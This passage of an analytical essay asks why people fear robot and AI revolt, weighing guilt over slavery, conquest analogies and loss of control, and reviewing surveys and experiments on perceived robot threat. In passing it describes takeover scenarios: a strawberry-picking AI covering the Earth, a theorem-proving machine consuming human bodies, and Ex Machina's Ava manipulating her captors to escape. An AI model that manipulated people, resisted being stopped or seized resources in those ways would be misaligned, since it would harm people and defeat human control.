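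LaGrandeur also finds signs of a bad conscience in Aristotle's writing on slavery. Aristotle argues that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reasoning but cannot reason themselves. Yet he imagines that his automatic tools, which stand in for slaves, perceive in advance what their master needs, which sounds very much like reasoning. He also admits that people enslaved only by force or law are not friends to their masters. LaGrandeur takes the need to defend slavery at all as a sign of qualms about it. But Aristotle was answering other Greeks who held that slavery was unjust, and people can defend a practice against critics without sharing their doubts.

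Medieval and Renaissance stories show fear of losing control of artificial servants more clearly than guilt about using them. LaGrandeur (2013), in *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today*, discusses Robert Greene's play about Friar Bacon, who wants a talking bronze head to build a wall around England, and Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, in which Prospero rules an island through the spirits he commands. Such servants extend their masters' powers but are hard to control, so the master risks becoming the slave. Replying to a reader, LaGrandeur says there is little evidence that Western writers of the time worried that it was wrong to use an intelligent artificial being as a tool, because people had rationalised slavery. He says most agreed with Aristotle that some intelligent beings were naturally subservient, and that Jewish teaching gave the golem a lower status because it was man-made,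 not very clever and, above all, mute.

Fear of the disobedient artificial servant seems to have flourished among people who saw nothing wrong with having one, which is a problem for the guilt explanation. A defender could reply that people only rationalise what troubles them. But if both confessions and their absence count as signs of guilt, nothing could disprove the theory.

### Why the Robots rebel in *R.U.R.*

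*R.U.R.* is the best case for the guilt explanation, because Čapek wrote about workers. His brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, which Blackbird (2022), citing the Oxford English Dictionary, translates as forced labour or drudgery. *Robota* was the work serfs had to do on their lord's land. The synopsis printed with the English text of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* gave English audiences a milder meaning, since it translates "robot" as the Czech for "worker".

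Labour historian Tobias Higbie's *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (2012) recounts the plot and reception of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* Rossum's factory, on a remote island, makes Robots from living matter and sells them by the thousand. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises that within ten years nobody will be poor or have to work. Helena Glory, a visitor from the Humanity League, comes to free the Robots but marries Domin instead. Dr Gall, a company scientist, explains that the first Robots felt no pain and let the machinery crush their limbs, so the company must make them feel pain to protect its product. When a Robot seizes up with "Robot Cramp", the company scraps it.

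Ten years later, governments have turned Robot soldiers on human beings, hardly any children are being born, and the Robots have formed an international organisation. Helena burns the secret formula for making them. The managers plan to build "National Robots" in every country. These would hate Robots from other factories and so never unite, but the rebellion reaches the island first. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Without the formula, the Robots are dying out too, until two of the most advanced fall in love.

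Čapek gives the Robots plenty to resent, but their leader, Radius, justifies their revolt by human example. He has worked in the factory library and learned from history how masters behave. He tells Alquist that "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings", and adds, "Read history." Čapek blames people as much for the example they have set as for mistreating the Robots. The last humans are sorry mostly for themselves. While they wait for the attack, Domin insists that he only wanted to free people from drudgery, Alquist mocks his wish to be a superman, and Helena regrets having had no children.

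Čapek's comments on the play are also mostly about other subjects. He told the London Saturday Review that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". In *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, John M. Jordan connects this remark with Čapek's horror at the weapons of the First World War. Čapek also complained to London critics that he was much more interested in men than in Robots, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. In a newspaper column, Čapek (1935) described his "insurgent robots, striving for a soul" as a protest against the "mechanical superstition of our times". He feared revolt as well, but took an unflattering view of the rebels. In a letter that Higbie quotes, he worried that somebody might lead "the ignorant mass man against the world and God", as he had led his Robots on stage.

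### Reviewers and trade unionists

*R.U.R.* opened in New York in October 1922 and ran for more than 180 performances. Industrial workers were striking in unprecedented numbers, and the Bolsheviks had recently won a civil war. Many writers on the play treated the Robots as workers but disagreed about whose side to take.

Mainstream reviewers mostly sided with the human characters. John Corbin of the New York Times compared the plot to a bestseller by Lothrop Stoddard, who blamed revolutions on "inferior, and degenerate elements" and thought that charity had helped such people survive. Corbin concluded that civilisation's true enemy was "the mechanized human being", not the machine. A reader in Brooklyn blamed reformers for building libraries for workers whom the factory told not to think, arguing that a little knowledge was dangerous. Robert Allerton Parker of the Independent saw a proletariat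 that might swamp "the finer values of civilization" by numbers. His only objection was that real workers, unlike Robots, could easily reproduce.

The labour press found the play much less frightening. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, reported that the Robots kill all the "people", and explained that this meant the ruling class. The electrical workers' journal admired the Robots' "gift for revolt" and described them as workers who formed a union, took over the world and ran it for Robots. But *Labor Age* thought Čapek gave a weak answer to how workers would rule once they had won.

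The pattern Higbie describes is nearly the opposite of what the guilt explanation predicts. The writers most willing to call the revolt just were those who enjoyed it, while those who found it threatening thought the rebels stupid or degenerate. The second group seem to have feared revolt without feeling guilty. However, the evidence is a handful of published reviews, and reviewers who felt guilty might not have said so in a newspaper such as the New York Times. The labour writers also had little reason to feel guilty, since they thought of themselves as the Robots.

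Victor Olander, an Illinois union leader, came closer to expressing guilt. In speeches to union conventions in the late 1920s, he used *R.U.R.* to attack employers. He said that to produce one American worker, two migrants had to cross the Atlantic, find jobs, meet, build a home and raise a child through school and an apprenticeship. Employers who paid barely enough to survive on were refusing to meet that cost, he argued, and so were turning people into robots. But Olander also blamed the skilled unions for ignoring "great hordes of unskilled workers" moving from factory to factory. He wanted the unions to recruit these workers and did not warn that the workers would take revenge.

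### How the rebel became a rival

During the 1920s and 1930s, the popular image of the robot changed from a worker to a machine that replaced workers. Higbie traces the change partly through costumes. In the first New York production of R.U.R., the Robots wore plain uniforms and angular haircuts and could pass for people. By 1929 they wore riveted helmets. In January of that year, a British showman arrived in New York with a metal figure that could stand, sit and answer questions, and had "R.U.R." across its chest. In 1931 the American Federation of Musicians ran advertisements that portrayed "canned music" as a robot putting cinema musicians out of work. In 1933 the New York Times remarked that the word "robot" had once meant men reduced to machines, and now meant machines raised almost to the level of humanity.

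Higbie gives two reasons for the change besides mass unemployment. Labour writers had successfully attacked the picture of workers as a mindless horde, and business had gained control over how people imagined industry. The robot remained a threat even after its connection with rebellious workers weakened. People who feared unemployment had no reason to feel guilty towards the machine taking their jobs, and were more likely to think its owners had wronged them.

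Advertisers, meanwhile, kept using the language of slavery openly. In 1926 General Electric illustrated an advertisement headed "Slaves" with a dark-skinned man under a heavy load, and told readers that electric motors "are America's slaves". In late 1930 a Westinghouse engineer, Phillips Thomas, showed a Chicago audience a rubber robot with black skin and overalls that the company had named Rastus, after a character from minstrel shows. Thomas aimed a beam of light at the robot from a bow and arrow, and an apple fell off its head. The robot also bowed, mumbled a few words and swept the floor. In *The American Robot*, the historian Dustin Abnet (2020) argues that Westinghouse built its mechanical men to calm people who had seen robots rampage through films and magazines, and that Rastus was the plainest example of this reassurance. A 1950s advertisement that Singler (2018) quotes in *AI slaves*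 promised that slavery would be back by 1965, but this time "we won't fight a Civil War over them".

A company would hardly advertise robots as slaves to customers who found slavery painful to think about. These campaigns are better evidence of fear of revolt than of guilt, since they offered a slave who could not rebel. The advertiser who promised robot slaves by 1965 even told readers not to be alarmed. The campaigns do not rule out guilt, though, because advertisers often joke about uncomfortable subjects to put customers at ease.

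Singler, an anthropologist who studies ideas about AI, traces the expectation of revolt to the belief that servitude is "antithetical to minds", so any minds that engineers build will want to be free. Someone with this belief can fear a revolt without feeling any historical guilt. The belief can also mislead people. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called a paper "Robots Should Be Slaves" because she thought of robots only as property. In Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising*, Bryson says she regrets the title, because people cannot stop thinking of slaves as human beings and took her to mean that robots could be human and still deserve bad treatment.

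### White robots and slave revolts

Later science fiction returned to the robot as slave. The replicants of *Blade Runner* (1982) are artificial people whom a corporation makes as soldiers and sex slaves with very short lives, and they kill the man who designed them. A critic in Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* claims that the robot stories people remember are almost all slave revolts, and that films whose machines have suffered no oppression tend to fall flat. The critic admits that Skynet, which nobody has mistreated, is an exception. So is the equally unharmed computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which tells its makers that they can coexist with it on its terms. If the critic is right about the rest, writers may give robots a history of slavery simply to supply a motive, since a villain with a grievance is more interesting than one without.

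The literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei argues in Technosphere Magazine that nineteenth-century writers could describe intelligent machines only in the language of slavery, because slaves already occupied a place somewhere between human, animal and tool. He reads the humans in *R.U.R.* as whites and the Humanity League as abolitionists. In Samuel Butler's work he finds a race of machines whose uprising is "historical comeuppance" for their masters. This reading fits *R.U.R.* better than Butler. In his 1863 letter, Butler predicts that the machines will look after people kindly, and he urges people to make war on them. In *Erewhon* the humans destroy the machines before any uprising can begin.

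Chude-Sokei also argues that slavery gave Wiener a moral example of how not to treat the new machines. In his 1960 article, Wiener drew a practical lesson from slavery as well. He imagined a Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman and must often have controlled his owner's actions. Wiener concluded that nobody can have a servant who is both completely intelligent and completely obedient. This is true no matter how the Roman treats the philosopher or whether he feels guilty about owning him.

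Film-makers have mostly cast white actors as robots, though one would expect them to cast Black actors if robots stood for slaves in the minds of white audiences. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) point out that the Terminator, the *Blade Runner* replicants and Ava in *Ex Machina* (2014) are all white, and that even HAL has a white actor's voice. They attribute this to white people's old habit of associating intelligence, professional work and power with themselves. They argue that white audiences cannot imagine being surpassed by people they have treated as inferior, so these audiences picture the conqueror as a better version of themselves. This explains the casting quite well, but it describes a fear of superiors, whereas guilt over slavery would make people fear those they had wronged.

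Cave and Dihal find the history of servitude more in people's hopes than in their fears. They argue that a white robot servant would let a white family live in comfort without meeting, or even thinking about, the women of colour who now do much of the cleaning and caring. They call their method qualitative, and some of their evidence is thin. For example, their image search for "artificial intelligence" produced only two pictures of humanoid robots among its top results, both white. In *More than Skin Deep* (2021), Shelley Park replied that they needed to say more about gender and the many forms that whiteness takes.

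Cave and Dihal also summarise experiments on racial bias towards robots. When Bartneck and colleagues changed the colour of a small humanoid robot to match photographs of Black or white people, between 53 and 70 per cent of participants gave it the matching race. That study and one by Addison and colleagues also used a video game in which players must shoot only armed targets. In earlier versions with human targets, players had shot armed Black men faster than armed white men, and had been slower to hold fire when an unarmed man was Black. Players of the robot version, whatever their own race, showed a similar bias against the darker robots.

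These are the best results in this literature because they show people transferring a racial sense of threat to machines. But that sense of threat is a stereotype about who is dangerous, and a person can hold it without remorse. The stereotype also cannot explain fear of the Terminator, because he is white.

In 1983 the Detroit duo Cybotron released "Clear", a track in which machines take over and erase everything human. Mudede (2024), in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, hears it as a celebration because the takeover clears the way for a new day. Like Knuuti, who cheered the Robots on, Cybotron's listeners could enjoy the revolt because they did not have to imagine themselves as the masters.

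### Mechanical maids and dangerous women

Many artificial servants were female, like most human household servants. According to *Paradoxes of Perfection*, the medieval engineer al-Jazari illustrated mechanical slave girls that filled a king's glass with wine. The chapter also discusses stories about clockwork maids by two nineteenth-century women, under a heading about housemaids out of control. The only reason Rossum's factory makes female Robots is that customers are used to women as servants and typists.

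Rachel Adams's *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* (2020) responds to Cave and Dihal's scheme of four hopes and four matching fears, drawn from 300 works. Adams argues that when a machine is female, people's hopes and fears about it are hard to separate. She argues that companies give assistants such as Siri and Alexa feminine traits to reconcile the two, because people associate femininity with service. If this is right, a woman's voice should make the same software seem less threatening, which an experiment could test. On this account, designers are reassuring customers who want a servant but worry about getting a rival, so the argument doesn't depend on guilt.

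In an essay of the early 1980s on Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the critic Andreas Huyssen argued that men's fear of technology had merged with their fear of women's sexuality, since both seemed to be forces that men had to master. In the film, the inventor Rotwang gives a robot the appearance of Maria, a woman who preaches patience to the workers. The false Maria seduces rich men in a nightclub and incites the workers to smash the machines. The destruction floods the workers' homes, and the crowd burns her at the stake.

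The anthropologist Morton Klass (1983) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from magazine science fiction in *The Artificial Alien*. Western stories usually make the alien a sexual threat, but Klass found that robots hardly ever were one. Some covers showed a robot carrying off a woman, but these seemed much rarer than covers with a bug-eyed monster. He suggested that the lack of sexual threat helped people grow fond of robots, as they might of a pet or a permanent underling. It also counts against a simple reading of robot fear as racial fear. White Americans' fear of Black men very often included a fear of rape, so if the whole of that fear had been transferred to robots, the fear of rape should have been too. Klass based his judgement on wide reading and did not count covers.

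*Ex Machina* combines servitude with sexuality, and guilt explains only part of its ending. *Female Robots and AI in Science Fiction Cinema* (Jones, 2025) describes Ava as a captive who has to prove to two men that she is conscious and marketable. She manipulates both and wins her freedom, and other people lose their lives as a result. Killing Nathan, who built her and locked her up, is easy to see as justice. But Ava also leaves Caleb, who has helped her escape, shut inside the house. He hardly deserves it, and the film does not show her hating him, but he is the only person left who knows what she is.

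### Columbus and the gorillas

Expert warnings about AI also draw on conquest. In a 2010 television series, Hawking compared a visit from advanced aliens to Columbus's arrival in America, which went badly for the people already there. He extended the alien comparison to AI in a 2014 newspaper article with Russell and two physicists. They wrote that people would not simply wait if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, yet were doing more or less that with AI.

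In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether people could keep control of their future alongside much more intelligent machines, and he calls this "the gorilla problem". Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to human beings. Gorillas now survive only where people let them, although hardly anyone dislikes them.

When machines are compared to Columbus and humanity to the people he found, or machines to humans and humanity to gorillas, the roles in a slave revolt are reversed. Columbus had no grievance against the people he found, and humans have none against gorillas. So although a critic may see a guilty conscience in these comparisons, they cannot express the idea that machines will punish their masters for mistreating them.

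Comparisons with colonial conquest could still express a broader kind of guilt, a feeling that conquerors would have no right to complain if somebody conquered them. The narrator of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) says that before judging the Martians too harshly, people should remember how European settlers exterminated the Tasmanians, and ask whether humans are merciful enough to complain. Hawking and Russell don't draw this moral. They use their examples to show what can happen to the weaker side when power is very unequal, and a descendant of the people Columbus met could use Hawking's example in the same way.

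Conquest is an imperfect precedent for AI. European conquerors in the Americas owed much of their success to diseases that killed most of the population and to local allies with enemies of their own, so their victories do not show what superior intelligence alone can do. The comparison with gorillas is also imperfect, because gorillas did not design humans, while people are designing AI and can decide how to train it. Russell's proposal that developers build machines that are unsure what people want relies on this ability.

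### Measuring guilt

Higbie, LaGrandeur, Chude-Sokei, and Cave and Dihal interpret plays, pictures and reviews. They establish that slavery and forced labour are common themes in robot stories and that some audiences noticed. But they did not measure guilt in people who fear AI, and a theme can be common in stories without being the reason anyone is afraid.

A questionnaire could begin to test whether guilt about slavery contributes to fear of a machine revolt. Psychologists already ask people how guilty they feel about what their own group has done to others, and could compare the answers with how likely the same people think a machine revolt is. But people who feel guilty about slavery probably also differ from others in their politics, and may distrust technology companies for other reasons.

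An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to write about something cheap they had bought whose makers were badly paid, and the other half to write about an ordinary purchase. The study should not mention slavery or rebellion, because a reminder of past revolts could frighten people without making them feel guilty. Everyone would then read about a household robot with the same abilities, whose owner is considerate in one version and overworks and insults it in the other. Participants would say how likely the robot was to harm its owner, and separately whether the owner would deserve it.

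If guilt explains the fear, people who have just thought about underpaid workers should expect more harm, especially from the robot with the cruel owner. If that robot worried people equally whether or not they had thought about the workers, they would be applying what they know about mistreated servants, which doesn't require guilt. Guilt might also make a revolt seem fairer but no more likely. It would then help explain why audiences sympathise with Čapek's Robots, but not why they fear them.

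## Fear of losing control to machines and to their owners

People can dread a machine they have never mistreated because they depend on it and cannot stop it. Critics who explain the fear of rogue machines this way disagree about what people feel they have lost control to. Some think it is technology as a whole, which has become too large and tangled for anyone to control. Others think it is the people who own the technology, and that the hostile machine represents them. The disagreement matters in practice because a government can regulate an owner, but nobody can negotiate with a process that no one is in charge of.

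### Technology that answers to nobody

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) collected two centuries of warnings that technology had escaped human control. The physicist Werner Heisenberg wrote that technical civilisation had gone "far beyond any control through human forces". The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought people were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them. Winner found the idea that technology was out of control bizarre on its face and wanted to know why so many sensible people believed it.

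Winner argues that experience had undermined three old beliefs about tools: that people understand what they make, that they control it, and that it is neutral, so that any good or harm comes from the user. These beliefs hold for a hammer, but hardly anyone understands more than a small part of the technology they rely on, which is why most people are helpless when it breaks. Weapons programmes and other large systems seem to grow by their own momentum. Tools also lead people to adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, which Winner calls reverse adaptation. A school would do this if it stopped teaching whatever its exam software could not mark.

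On this account, people fear losing control of machines because they expected to have it. Winner points out that "out of control" alarms only those who think a thing ought to be under control, and that not every culture expects this. He finds the Western expectation most clearly in Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who urged people around 1620 to extend human dominion over nature. Western writers have mostly described technology in terms of master and slave, with little room for sharing power. That may help explain why so many takeover plots can end only with humans or machines ruling.

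Winner admits that the idea of runaway technology is a "convenient receptacle" for all kinds of anxieties, and it also makes a convenient excuse. At his trial in Nuremberg, Hitler's armaments minister Albert Speer warned of "unleashed technology", as if the machinery shared the blame for what the regime had done. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men". He objected to similar talk about people in the grip of their weapons because it discouraged anyone from finding out who was making the decisions.

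*Reframing Technocracy* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) quotes a passage in which Winner accepts the point but would still rather ask "What governs?" than "Who governs?" He wants to know whether the same pressures would prevail whoever held power. This suggests a rough test, which is whether new managers would change the course of a weapons programme. If they would, Melman is right that the managers are in control. If they would face the same rivals and contracts and act much as the old ones did, the system is out of control in a real sense, even though it consists entirely of people.

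The speech that first drew Winner to the subject expressed both fears. In December 1964 the student activist Mario Savio told a crowd at Berkeley to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. He also told them to warn "the people who own it" that it would not run until the students were free.

Winner suggests that people sometimes dismantle or unplug a system for a while to learn how much they have come to depend on it. Penguin Random House's description of his book calls this remedy epistemological luddism. It works only on systems that people can still unplug, and they could not count on being able to unplug Russell's coffee robot.

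### Chiang's devil in Silicon Valley

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang puts the owners in the foreground. Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News in December 2017, starts from an example that the entrepreneur Elon Musk had given of how AI could end civilisation. The argument goes as follows:

1. In Musk's example, an AI with the task of picking strawberries turns the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. It has no malice, and humanity dies as a side effect.
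2. Nothing about superintelligence makes this the likely outcome. The idea is so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems that nobody can understand.
3. Technology companies, however, already behave like the strawberry picker. They try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and reach a monopoly, whatever the damage.
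4. The people who run these companies could stop and ask whether this is a good idea, but the market doesn't reward them for asking.
5. Billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates assume that a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude.
6. What they fear is therefore unchecked capitalism in disguise, "a devil in their own image".

As an example of the behaviour in the third step, Chiang describes how Uber persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings as drivers. He doesn't accuse anyone of raising a false alarm to distract the public. If that were the plan, he argues, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI.

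Chiang has since extended the claim from billionaires to everyone. In a 2021 podcast interview, reported in Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he described fears of technology as fears of how capitalism will use it against people. In a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, quoted in Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), he called capitalism a machine that will do "whatever it takes" to stop people from turning it off. Mitchell, the computer scientist who doubts that an intelligent agent asked for coffee would seize the world's resources, told Quanta Magazine that people are modelling their AI fantasies on the big corporation.

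In Chiang's theory of projection, the fear reflects the habits of an institution rather than a hidden wish to hurt anyone. The chief executive in his fourth step is capable of better judgement but would be punished for using it, and so would a successor. Chiang's corporation is therefore also a runaway system in Winner's sense, even though it has owners.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, answered a month later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that corporations resemble the feared AI but denies that this makes the fear absurd. He calls both optimisation processes, which push relentlessly towards one result, as evolution does towards reproduction and markets do towards money. Facebook's employees know that people value time with friends away from a screen, but the company has little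 incentive to act on this. An AI could understand human values and ignore them for the same reason. Alexander compares Chiang to someone who notices that a fusion power plant would resemble a star and concludes that nobody will ever build such a plant.

This is a good answer to Chiang's sixth step. The corporation makes the strawberry picker easier to believe in, since it is an existing example of something that does harm without malice and that its own members struggle to stop. Chiang could reply that it took a whole economy to produce corporations, and that engineers need not build machines on the same pattern. But that reply is about how people will build AI, not why they fear it.

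Alexander also distrusts the diagnosis. He writes that when a patient says her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she hates them and is projecting, and then be shocked to learn that the husband abuses them. He thinks anyone who looks for resemblances will find them, and he demonstrates this with a deliberately absurd argument that black holes must be a projection by physicists, because stars of the profession such as Einstein suck up the university funds that should go to the humanities. Psychoanalytic readings of robot films have the same problem, because they can make any example fit.

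Finally, Alexander objects that the theory did not come from Silicon Valley. As far as he recalls, Bostrom worked it out at Oxford and Yudkowsky in Chicago. Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers took it seriously before the billionaires did. Wiener's warning dates from 1960, before there were internet start-ups whose behaviour could be projected onto machines. However, Wiener's example of the bottle factory shows that business supplied some of the imagery from early on, although the businessman in it is the victim.

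Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was criticizing capitalism and wanted companies to behave better. Another noted that Alexander had not answered the second step, about the genie and the mathematician. One reader answered it for him, writing that a machine that cared only about proving theorems would turn the atoms of people's bodies into more of its own brain. This is Bostrom's argument about the machine that calculates pi, and it undermines the second step. Chiang has also argued against the warnings directly. Olsen describes a 2021 article in which Chiang examines the assumptions behind the kind of intelligence explosion Good predicted and finds them implausible. The merit of that argument does not depend on whether billionaires worry about AI.

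### Robots that can ignore commands

Winner and Chiang did not ask frightened people what they were afraid of. Psychologists have come closer to doing so, using two terms from research on hostility between human groups. A realistic threat endangers people's safety, jobs or resources, while an identity threat endangers their sense of being special or distinct. A robot that takes over a warehouse job poses a realistic threat, and one that writes good poetry may pose an identity threat even if no poet loses income.

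Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. Some participants were told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as more of a realistic threat and more of a threat to human identity, had more negative attitudes to them, and was more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of perceived threat helped to explain these attitudes, but realistic threat often explained more.

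This experiment supports the control explanation more directly than any film or novel can, since the researchers changed how controllable the robots seemed and the sense of threat changed with it. But the video combined acting alone with being able to disobey, and acting alone is not always threatening, since nobody worries about a dishwasher running unsupervised. The experiment also gives no reason to think that participants were expressing a deeper anxiety, because a robot that can ignore a command to stop is an obvious safety problem.

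### Losing status instead of control

On a rival view, people mind being surpassed or copied more than they mind losing control, so even an obedient android can alarm them. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, base their version on the finding that people want their own group to be different from others and feel threatened when another group becomes too similar. They compare humanlike androids to impostors, who claim to belong to a group without meeting its conditions and are treated harshly when its real members find out.

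In the second of their two studies, participants rated how much mechanical robots, humanoids and androids each undermined the distinction between humans and machines. They rated androids highest, which helped to explain why they expected androids to do the most damage. However, the study's measure of damage included damage to human identity. People who think androids blur what it means to be human would be expected to think androids harm human identity too, so the result is weak evidence that they expect androids to hurt anyone.

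Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested the effects of a robot's looks and ability together. They made a four-minute mock documentary and showed versions of it to 311 Americans. The interviewer talked either to the Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair and skin that was built to look like its engineer, or to NAO, which has a human shape but is clearly a machine. The robot said either that robots of its generation could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, or only that they could do these things. Participants then rated the threat from robots in general on a scale from 1 to 7.

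| Robot in the film | Realistic threat: can do the tasks / outperforms humans | Identity threat: can do the tasks / outperforms humans |
|---|---|---|
| Android (Geminoid HI-2) | 4.33 / 4.88 | 3.87 / 4.56 |
| Humanoid (NAO) | 4.49 / 4.25 | 3.74 / 3.65 |

If people mainly feared losing their place as the most capable beings on Earth, the claim that robots outperform humans should have raised identity threat whichever robot made it. It did so only when the robot also looked human, and the researchers had not expected that. The android that outperformed humans was also the only one that raised realistic threat, and it lowered average support for robotics research from 5.94 to 5.12 out of 10. Participants who saw one kind of threat tended to see the other, with a correlation of 0.65. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.)

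The researchers suggest that viewers may assume a robot that looks like a machine is under human control. If they are right, the status explanation partly depends on the control explanation. They also suspect that films in which androids fight humans influenced viewers. Because the study used only two robots, it is hard to separate the effect of the Geminoid's looks from the effect of anything else that made it less appealing, such as seeming less friendly.

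Status may still matter for AI that has no body. Ferrari and colleagues mention researcher Frédéric Kaplan's argument that whenever a machine masters something people thought uniquely human, such as chess, people have to redefine what makes them special. Being surpassed may well be upsetting, but someone can feel humbled by a chess program without expecting it to take over.

### Who is plotting with whom

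None of these robots had an owner, but some people do think about owners. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which 900 Japanese people commented on videos of humanlike robots in everyday life, and a common worry was that the robots would be used for evil. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies that tested both fears, with a total of 1,897 participants. The studies measured belief in conspiracy theories, which hold that a malicious group is secretly causing important events. In one kind of AI conspiracy theory, powerful people use AI to watch and manipulate everyone else. In another, AI itself is plotting to control humanity.

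In the first study, a survey, 300 Americans rated AI in general for its intelligence, its transparency, its autonomy (whether it can operate without human help) and how well its interests match those of humans. They also rated ten statements about conspiracies, half with human plotters and half with AI plotters. One of the AI statements was "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity."

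People who thought AI more autonomous believed more of the conspiracy theories, with a correlation of 0.32. Those who thought its interests matched human ones believed fewer (−0.19). Perceived intelligence made no reliable difference (0.09), and perceived transparency made none. This agrees with Myers and Everett's finding that people do not expect a cleverer machine to be worse. People are suspicious of machines that act by themselves or for somebody else.

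Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between believing that people plot with AI and believing that AI plots against people, so high that they combined the two beliefs into one score. Neither Winner's nor Chiang's explanation can easily be the whole story, because they treat as alternatives two suspicions that most people hold or reject together. But the survey did not measure how prone people were to conspiracy theories in general. Some respondents may believe in plots of every kind, and some may tend to agree with statements in questionnaires.

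The researchers then compared four feelings that might connect autonomy with conspiracy beliefs: a sense that AI threatens society, a sense that it threatens oneself, a lack of control and a feeling of powerlessness. Threat to society accounted for most of the explained connection, with an indirect effect of 0.107. Lack of control accounted for much less (0.031, only just statistically significant), and the other two had no reliable indirect effect.

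The study counts against personal helplessness as the main source of suspicion of AI, but it leaves open whether people fear that humanity as a whole is losing control. The control question was whether AI had made important areas of participants' own lives, such as work, free time and family, hard for them to influence. Most said it had not, and the average answer was 1.99 out of 7. People can feel in control of their own lives and still worry that no government will be able to restrain AI.

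The other three studies were experiments with imaginary products. In one, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, which recommends goods in a shopping app. In another, 400 Americans read about ChatBanker, which chats with a bank's customers. In the last, 400 Americans and 397 people in China read about a revised ShopWise. Some participants read that the system needed instructions or information from its users, and others that it worked without them. The researchers also varied whether it put its users' interests first or those of the company (the app's developers or the bank).

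| Average conspiracy belief, from 1 to 7 | Needs users' input / works without it | Serves users / serves the company |
|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, United States | 2.83 / 3.74 | 2.97 / 3.61 |
| ChatBanker, United States | 2.59 / 3.13 | 2.60 / 3.10 |
| ShopWise, United States and China | 2.73 / 3.43 | 2.70 / 3.45 |

Giving a system more autonomy and having it serve the company each made people more suspicious in every experiment, and by similar amounts. Chiang's explanation predicts the effect of serving the company, but not the effect of autonomy. If people feared only the owners, a system on the user's side should have seemed harmless however much it did by itself. The view that people fear only runaway technology does not explain why a system that waited for instructions still aroused more suspicion when it worked for the company.

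The experiments have several weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues conveyed the danger of autonomy largely through privacy, and readers could reasonably suppose that a shopping app that needs no instructions must be watching its customers closely. One of the survey's statements, that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly, only exaggerates what many companies openly do. A high score therefore need not mean a wild belief, and even the highest averages in the table were below the middle of the scale. In the first ShopWise experiment, perceived threat to society explained the effect of autonomy but not of company interests, while the ChatBanker experiment found the reverse. It explained both effects in the last experiment and in the pooled data. Even there, it is uncertain whether the sense of threat came before the belief in a plot, because people who already believe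 in one will naturally feel that society is under threat.

### People who feel that others run their lives

If fear of AI expressed a general feeling of helplessness, people who think outside forces run their lives should fear it most. Psychologists call this belief an external locus of control, while people with an internal locus of control believe their own efforts decide what happens. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,849 Arabic speakers in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine, with an average age of 21. Participants rated their fear of things such as robots that make their own decisions.

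Fear of AI had a correlation of only 0.11 with an external locus of control and 0.04 with an internal one. It was more strongly linked to intolerance of uncertainty, meaning distress at not knowing what will happen. Its correlation was 0.24 with the tendency to worry about and prepare for the future, and 0.20 with the tendency to freeze when things are unclear. Participants with an external locus of control tended to freeze somewhat more, which gave them a very slight indirect link to fear. Their remaining link to fear was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for country, sex, area and internal locus of control. Participants with an internal locus of control worried more about the future, so they also had a small indirect link to fear, which is the opposite of what the helplessness explanation predicts.

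The result is weak partly because the researchers measured locus of control poorly. They had only two questions for each type, and the two for the external type barely agreed (their reliability was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect). The standard correction for unreliability in both measures raises the correlation from 0.11 to about 0.19, which still accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences in people's fear. One of the questions was whether "fate often gets in the way of my plans". Kerbage and colleagues note that belief in destiny brings serenity to many Muslims, so some participants who agreed may have been expressing faith rather than helplessness.

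The survey also ran only once, in July 2023, so it cannot show what causes what. Fear of AI might make people feel less in control, or a generally anxious person might score high on everything. Participants passed the questionnaire on to people they knew, and three quarters of the sample were women, so the sample does not represent the populations of the four countries.

### Whether the fear is about something else

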